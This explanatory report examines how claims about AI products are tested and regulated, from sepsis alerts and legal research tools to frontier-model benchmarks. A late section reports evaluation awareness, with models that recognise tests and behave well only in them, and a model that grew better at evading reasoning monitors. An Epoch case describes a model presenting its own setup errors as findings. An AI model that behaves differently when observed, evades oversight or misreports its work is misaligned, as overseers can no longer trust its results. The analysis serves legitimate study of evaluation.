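| Pieces | Under 1 severe error in 100,000 | Check about 300,000 summaries: no result | Hardly, at 25,000 hours | Pieces, or an auditor |

For seven of these ten products, the company could have run the check before sales began. The easiest check, on GPT-4's percentile, required only a different column of exam results.

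Running a check doesn't help much if the result stays in the small print, as the results for Mount Sinai's four extra emergencies did.

### Fixing the test in advance

A company that preregisters a test, as the Stanford team did, should file the scoring rule and main measure along with the questions. Suppose a product answers 80% of questions correctly on average, and its maker tries it on ten sets of 50 questions. The best of the ten scores will be about 89% by chance alone, and the company could truthfully advertise that figure. If the test is preregistered, readers can see how many sets there were and which one was meant to count.

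Preregistration would also have made the second look in the Manipal study obvious. If the researchers had filed a plan to compare each recommendation with the board's original decision, 73% would have been the main result and 93% a secondary one. But a company can preregister a poor measure, and it can still hide a bad score if it is allowed to withdraw its results before publication, as Vals AI permits.

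The plan also has to define the outcome. For a sepsis alert, it must state what counts as sepsis, when sepsis begins, and whether the test scores whole hospital stays or single predictions. No definition suits every purpose, so a company should choose one before testing and report results for any others alongside it. A vendor of legal AI would likewise have to define "hallucination" before testing.

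### Testing where people will use the product

In an external validation, testers leave the finished model unchanged. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the Michigan study.

Such a test does not need to be huge. A measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 true cases and about 4 with 400. Even 100 cases would be plenty to distinguish 80% from the 33% that Michigan found. But a result from one outside hospital does not establish accuracy at all the others. Emory and Michigan needed very different alert thresholds for the second version, so each buyer has some reason to repeat the test.

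The best way to repeat an accuracy test is probably *silent running*, in which the hospital connects the software to its live records but staff don't see the scores. After some months, researchers compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Testing on old records can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the records may contain laboratory results that arrived too late to help. Silent running uses only what was in the record when the software calculated each score.

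Silent running, which hides the alerts from staff, also keeps their responses from distorting the results. If a nurse sees a warning and acts on it, and the patient never becomes septic, the records will show a false alarm. But silent running can't show how staff would respond to the alerts, so a hospital still needs a trial, or at least close monitoring, after it turns them on.

A hospital would need about 2,400 stays to collect 100 sepsis cases at Michigan's rate of 4.1%, and about 5,600 at MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%.

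Every result should also come with the software version, the date and the settings. Vendors could keep a fixed set of unpublished cases and rerun it with each release, which would show whether an update had made anything worse. Customers could then have known whether the Stanford figures still applied to Lexis+ AI a year later.

Independent testers need an account, the version number and permission to publish. A vendor can reasonably ask to see the results first and reply to them, but the test isn't independent if the vendor can block publication. If Thomson Reuters had given the Stanford team access earlier, the team could have tested the right product the first time, which would have been better for the company too.

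### Reporting standards for published studies

TRIPOD+AI is one of two standards for what medical researchers should report in a paper. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in 2024, and it replaced a 2015 checklist. Its 27 items apply to studies that build or test a prediction model, and include where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing data, and whether they had registered a protocol.

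DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), is a reporting guideline for the stage when a few clinics first use a tool on real patients. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers must report the software version, how staff learned to use the tool, how often they followed its advice, and what errors occurred. A report of this kind on Google's eye screening should have included the rejected photographs.

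Both checklists are voluntary. Journals can require them, but neither applies to a company that publishes only a press release. They also govern only how researchers describe a study, so a paper can meet every item even if the study tested the wrong patients.

### The American rule on source attributes

Since January 2025, American hospitals have been able to see much of this information for the predictive tools that come with their records software. The federal office for health information technology (ONC) certifies that software, and 96% of hospitals had a certified system in 2021. Developers that supply a predictive tool must show users 31 *source attributes*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor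 it.

The HTI-1 rule requires disclosure but no new tests. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a description of external validation only "when available", so a developer that had never tested its model externally could comply. Still, a hospital committee that found no external results would know to ask the developer why they were missing.

The requirement is about to end. ONC's final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date, and a separate duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

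The office originally proposed to drop 34 certification requirements. It eventually cut 14 of the programme's 60, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It went ahead with its proposed change to source attributes, although most public comments on the change opposed it.

ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office then called itself, argued in its proposal that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened a source attribute. It had earlier forecast that better choices of sepsis model would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it saw no sign of those savings. It also cited complaints from developers that rivals outside the certification programme did not have the same duties.

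The complaint about rivals is fair. The office says it lacks the authority to cover everyone. The new rule requires nothing of any of the companies, which puts them on an equal footing.

The other two arguments are weaker. The office published its proposal less than a year after the duty began, which is too early to judge a ten-year forecast. Its evidence that clinicians lacked the time or training to read the attributes came from a letter by the developers' trade association. Bedside clinicians were also never the most likely readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters said the real readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety.

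From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to require it in the contract. A large hospital group can probably do that, but a small hospital buying from the company that already runs its records has much less bargaining power.

### Device rules in the United States and Europe

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. Congress exempted certain tools for health professionals in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January.

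To be exempt, a tool must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must offer recommendations to a professional rather than directives. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. If sold in the United States today, the kinds of product already described would probably fall as follows:

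| Kind of product | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads eye photographs or mammograms | Device | It analyses images |
| Sepsis alerts | Device | Staff have too little time to review the reasons |
| Ranked treatment options, as in Watson | Exempt, if doctors can review the basis | It supports a doctor's choice |
| Summaries of records, as from Pieces | Probably exempt | FDA lists patient summaries among its examples |
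| Medical advice to patients | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | The exemption covers only tools for professionals |

The sepsis entry follows from FDA's view that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The DocNotes blog *Clinical decision support* (2026) interprets the guidance the same way. ChatGPT Health is harder to classify because a product's status depends on its intended use, and OpenAI says it did not design the product for diagnosis or treatment.

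The FDA recommends that makers of exempt tools describe the data, the method and the results of validation studies in plain language, and identify any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. Doctors reading such a description of Watson should have learned that its training cases were invented. But the guidance is not binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

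In its 2026 guidance, FDA also asks for less than it did in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who compared the two versions in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found that FDA now accepts more general descriptions, which helps companies protect proprietary methods. In 2022, FDA treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. It now says it will not enforce the rules for some of these scores, such as an estimate of long-term heart risk based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still regulate a tool that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours.

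FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. Critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that its conditions went beyond the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

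In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from an outside body, which reviews the maker's clinical evidence, but the maker has to publish a summary of that evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices. The EU's AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems, including much medical software, to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The Act originally set August 2027 as the date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

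### What legal tools lack

No agency reviews legal research tools before sale, no rule lists what vendors must tell buyers, and law has no widely used counterpart to TRIPOD+AI. The AI Act treats software that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not the same kind of software when lawyers use it.

The main professional guidance for US lawyers on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It applies existing ethical duties, such as competence and confidentiality, to lawyers' use of these tools. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and they must check its output. How much checking is required depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since state authorities discipline lawyers, and it places no duties on vendors.

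That leaves the lawyer to find out how often a tool is wrong. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read every one if they have tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate.

The advice is sensible, but the opinion does not specify how large the smaller set should be. By the calculation used for Pieces, 30 summaries without an error rule out only error rates above 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the lawyer would have to check 300 and repeat the check after a major update. A large firm could do this, but a lawyer working alone could not and would be better served if the vendor published a test that someone else had checked.

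### Whether anyone uses the information

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested for bias. The true figure for accuracy testing may be lower, because hospitals were reporting on themselves and could count a brief look as a test. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have tested their models.

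The survey also found that 79% of the hospitals with models got at least some from the company that supplied their records software. This may partly explain why source attributes had so little visible effect. Labels help buyers choose between products, but a hospital that gets its sepsis model with its records system may never compare it with another.

Vendors' documents are also often incomplete. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with the combined items from 15 reporting guidelines. The median document covered 39% of the applicable items. That is a harsh standard, since no single guideline included all of them. In Europe, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documents for 14 certified radiology products. The median score was 29% and the lowest 6%.

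There is better evidence that checking is useful than that labels are. Medicare is trying out AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. "Nonalgorithmic" describes records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Those are not necessarily errors, since the software may be designed to refer doubtful cases to people, but outsiders could raise the question only because Medicare had kept the records.

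Publicity can also lead a company to allow outside testing, as it did when Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford team access to its main tool. None of this proves that disclosure improves patients' care or clients' cases, and no study appears to have tested that directly.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Companies have a real complaint about cost. ONC expects its new rule to save $108.1 million a year. The $1.55 billion figure is roughly the present value of saving that amount every year forever, discounted at 7%. However, it covers all 14 abolished requirements and seven revised ones, so it is not the cost of source attributes alone.

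Local testing is harder for small hospitals. One with 5,000 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 2% would take a year to see 100 cases. Requiring every hospital to repeat a full validation would be wasteful. A small hospital could pool its results with similar hospitals, or rely on a neighbour's test and run a shorter one of its own to look for gross failures.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection, at least to publishing results. The Michigan researchers measured the performance of Epic's model without needing the company to publish its formula, and none of the checks in the first table requires seeing a product's code. Secrecy matters more when checking whether a model saw the test questions in training, but testers can write new questions and keep them private.

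Products change faster than anyone can run large trials on them, as the trials at Penda showed, and requiring a new trial for each update would keep better versions away from patients. This is the hardest objection, but it doesn't apply to the many tests that take only days, as the Mount Sinai and Stanford teams showed.

A company could therefore rerun a fixed test with every release and save trials for changes in what the product does or who uses it. The FDA already allows something similar for medical devices. A maker can file a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the updates it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without filing a new application for each one.

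## What the cases imply for claims about frontier models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Watson and the sepsis model each did one job, but the developer of a frontier model makes dozens of claims at launch, about mathematics, programming, office work and safety. The developer still picks the tests, often reports the score from the setting that performed best, and sells the model for uses the tests did not cover.

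### The choice of test and setting

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the results by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record score of 170, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Each company could truthfully claim to lead by citing only the subject in which its model scored higher.

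GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the combined index. That is not much of a lead, because Epoch's figure for Fable 5.1 is also 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Users can also set how long a frontier model works on a problem. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 came first on another index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It took more than four minutes to begin an answer. A law firm could use the model this way to analyse documents overnight, but a doctor with a patient in the room would need to know its score at a faster setting.

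Developers sometimes report the time per task along with a model's score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Models compared on the same chart may also have been tested under different conditions. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model explores unfamiliar environments. MindStudio, a software vendor, says the launch chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. If so, the 99.9% can still be right, but the chart exaggerates the improvement.

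### Private tries on a public leaderboard

Companies have a further advantage if they are allowed to test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this happening on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

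Meta tested 27 private model versions on a leaderboard site before releasing Llama 4. The site did not require companies to publish every result or guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point difference was luck. If 27 equally good versions had that margin, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, which gives a company a wider range of scores to choose from. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

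Companies whose models appear often on Arena also collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks, so the gain was largely limited to Arena-style questions.

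Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The researchers also report the gain in their simulation inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. Neither problem affects the experiment with identical entries, which did not depend on anybody's judgement of the companies.

### What 445 benchmarks were measuring

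Even an accurately reported score can mislead if the test is poor. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for construct validity, or whether they measure what they are meant to. (Bean also led the Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public.) The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, narrowed them down with a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers.

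| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 78.2% figure overstates how many benchmarks had a settled definition, since almost half of those definitions were of something experts disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Given the 16.0% figure, a reader could not tell for most benchmarks whether a two-point lead was more than chance.

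A test can fail without anyone cheating, as one of the review's examples shows. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, on which language models do worse.

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024, and some later benchmarks are much closer to real work. GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations, supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

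Tests like GDPval have the same weakness as a written patient case, because somebody has already gathered the relevant facts and stated the problem. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests. They expect real usefulness to rise with scores, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model can do a whole job.

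### Claims that a computer can check

Mathematics avoids this problem when the result is a formal proof, which is written in a language a computer can check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anyone with the file can run a *proof checker*, a program that rejects the proof if any step does not follow. They don't have to trust Anthropic, but they do need to confirm that the theorem at the top is the intended one and that the proof adds no assumptions.

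A checked proof shows that the theorem follows. It doesn't confirm the 30-hour figure, or show how much people helped or how many other attempts failed. One success is enough to support a claim that a model *can* prove something, but a hospital wants to know how often a model is right.

A computer could check few claims in medicine or law this way. A program can confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but not that the case supports the argument.

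### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

Some gaps between promised and actual performance close quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

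| When | Best score | Projects out of 240 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index* |
| Mid-2026 | 4.17% | 10 | HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

The HCAMag headline was fair for the models of the time, but within months the best score was ten times as high.

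Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety says it paired the newer models it tested with stronger *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. Anthropic also reported the 41.3% figure itself, at a high-effort setting, and the same table lists only about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. But the margin of error on 240 projects is about six percentage points, so luck can't explain much of a rise this large.

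### Real work at Epoch

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is less self-contained. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

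That 65% is not a better result than 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because it counts requirements, while the index counts whole projects that a client might accept. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities, and a reader would have had to check the settings to notice the error.

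The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models, which had since reached the top of Epoch's index, and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee either.

This does not show that the models are useless, because the test covers only a handful of tasks at one research organisation. Epoch had also removed the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try and staff have partly handed it over to AI. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes the test more likely to find that AI falls short.

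A model can save time even when it fails a task. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report, or four hours to check and repair a model's draft. The model has failed by Epoch's standard but saved the employee six hours. But if the errors are as well hidden as the one in the experiment, four hours may not be enough to find them.

### When a company claims too little

The companies in the earlier cases had reason to exaggerate what their products could do. A developer reporting on the dangers of its models may instead have reason to understate their abilities, because abilities above a certain level can trigger safety commitments.

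In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

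The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, and Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could not have known how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

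A second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how fast the models themselves were improving. Most of the team judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

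In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. People's sincere impressions of a tool can be a poor measure of its benefit, as with the Nigerian health workers who valued the feedback they received.

Tests can also underestimate a model by being too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR had to rely on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not run research projects lasting several weeks on its own.

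### Claims that a model is safe

A safety claim, unlike a capability claim, is usually that a model cannot or will not do something harmful. OpenAI made both kinds of claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It called the model its most aligned and told customers they could delegate work to it with more confidence (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

A safety claim is harder to support. As with Pieces' summaries, a tester who runs 3,000 random trials and sees no harmful behaviour can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. That calculation assumes that the model behaves in the trials as it would in use. A sepsis model cannot distinguish a test from a real patient, but a language model may detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient opportunity to cause harm.

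Suppose the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 300 trials provide evidence about real use, and the highest rate of bad behaviour they can't rule out is 1 in 100, ten times higher than if all the trials counted. If the model recognises every trial as a test, the result provides no evidence about real use.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the model scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But it showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Recognising a test does not prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere, so its behaviour may be unchanged. It may also have become worse in ways the tests no longer catch, and it is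 impossible to tell which from the scores.

Other safety claims fail for the more ordinary reason that a safeguard isn't running. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in the August risk report that the filters had not run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months, about 133 million conversations in all. An outsider testing the public product would have found the filters working, so only someone with the company's records could have found the gap.

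### What outside testers can add

An outside tester can write tests that the developer has not seen and has no interest in passing. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute says this supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had already given the models' hacking ability.

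The institute also reported that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of the models' ability, but it does not show how likely they are to succeed against a defended company.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. If the evidence is poor, they have reason to distrust the developer's next conclusion even when this one is true. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

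A review's value depends on what the reviewers could see and publish, and both varied a great deal across METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a safety claim.

| Review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
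|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 business days of its own testing | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report alone | Veto or redact it; it did neither |
| Speed of progress, November | Internal data and interviews with staff, but no use of unreleased models | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

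Readers can check less of the November review than of the others, although it had by far the best access. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That is a better reason for secrecy than Epic had for withholding a formula, because in this case the internal data are the evidence. But METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

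### Which laws would reach an inflated claim

Several new laws require frontier developers to disclose information or accept checks. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, all from 2026.

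| Law or commitment | Main provisions | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
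| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers | These powers since 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies, by voluntary agreement | Due by 31 December 2026 |

The three state laws are mainly about catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. It could apply to a false claim that a model cannot help build a weapon, but it would not apply if a developer announced, on evidence as weak as Watson's, that its new model diagnoses patients as well as specialists do.

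Auditors would probably not catch the claim either. The Illinois audits and the White House accord focus on safety and internal controls, so an auditor would have little reason to ask how a company scored a medical benchmark. The six companies' minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies' deadline for hiring the auditors.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a check on inflated accuracy claims. It requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. A legal software vendor could use this information to question an inflated score, though a law firm that buys the vendor's product has no right to see it. The Commission could also find false claims by using its power to evaluate models, but it will probably use that power first to test for dangerous abilities.

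In the United States, the most direct remedy is still the ban on advertising claims that lack evidence, which the FTC enforced against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer." The ban also applies to frontier models, and if a developer sells a model for diagnosis, the rules for medical devices may apply too. Neither the ban nor the device rules require the developer to publish its tests.

The new laws are better suited to claims that understate a model's abilities, since a company that understates a dangerous ability also undermines its own safety framework. Even with such claims, wording like "not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to challenge when the company's own estimate was just under two. An auditor who could read both versions of the report, as METR did, might get the public one changed before publication.
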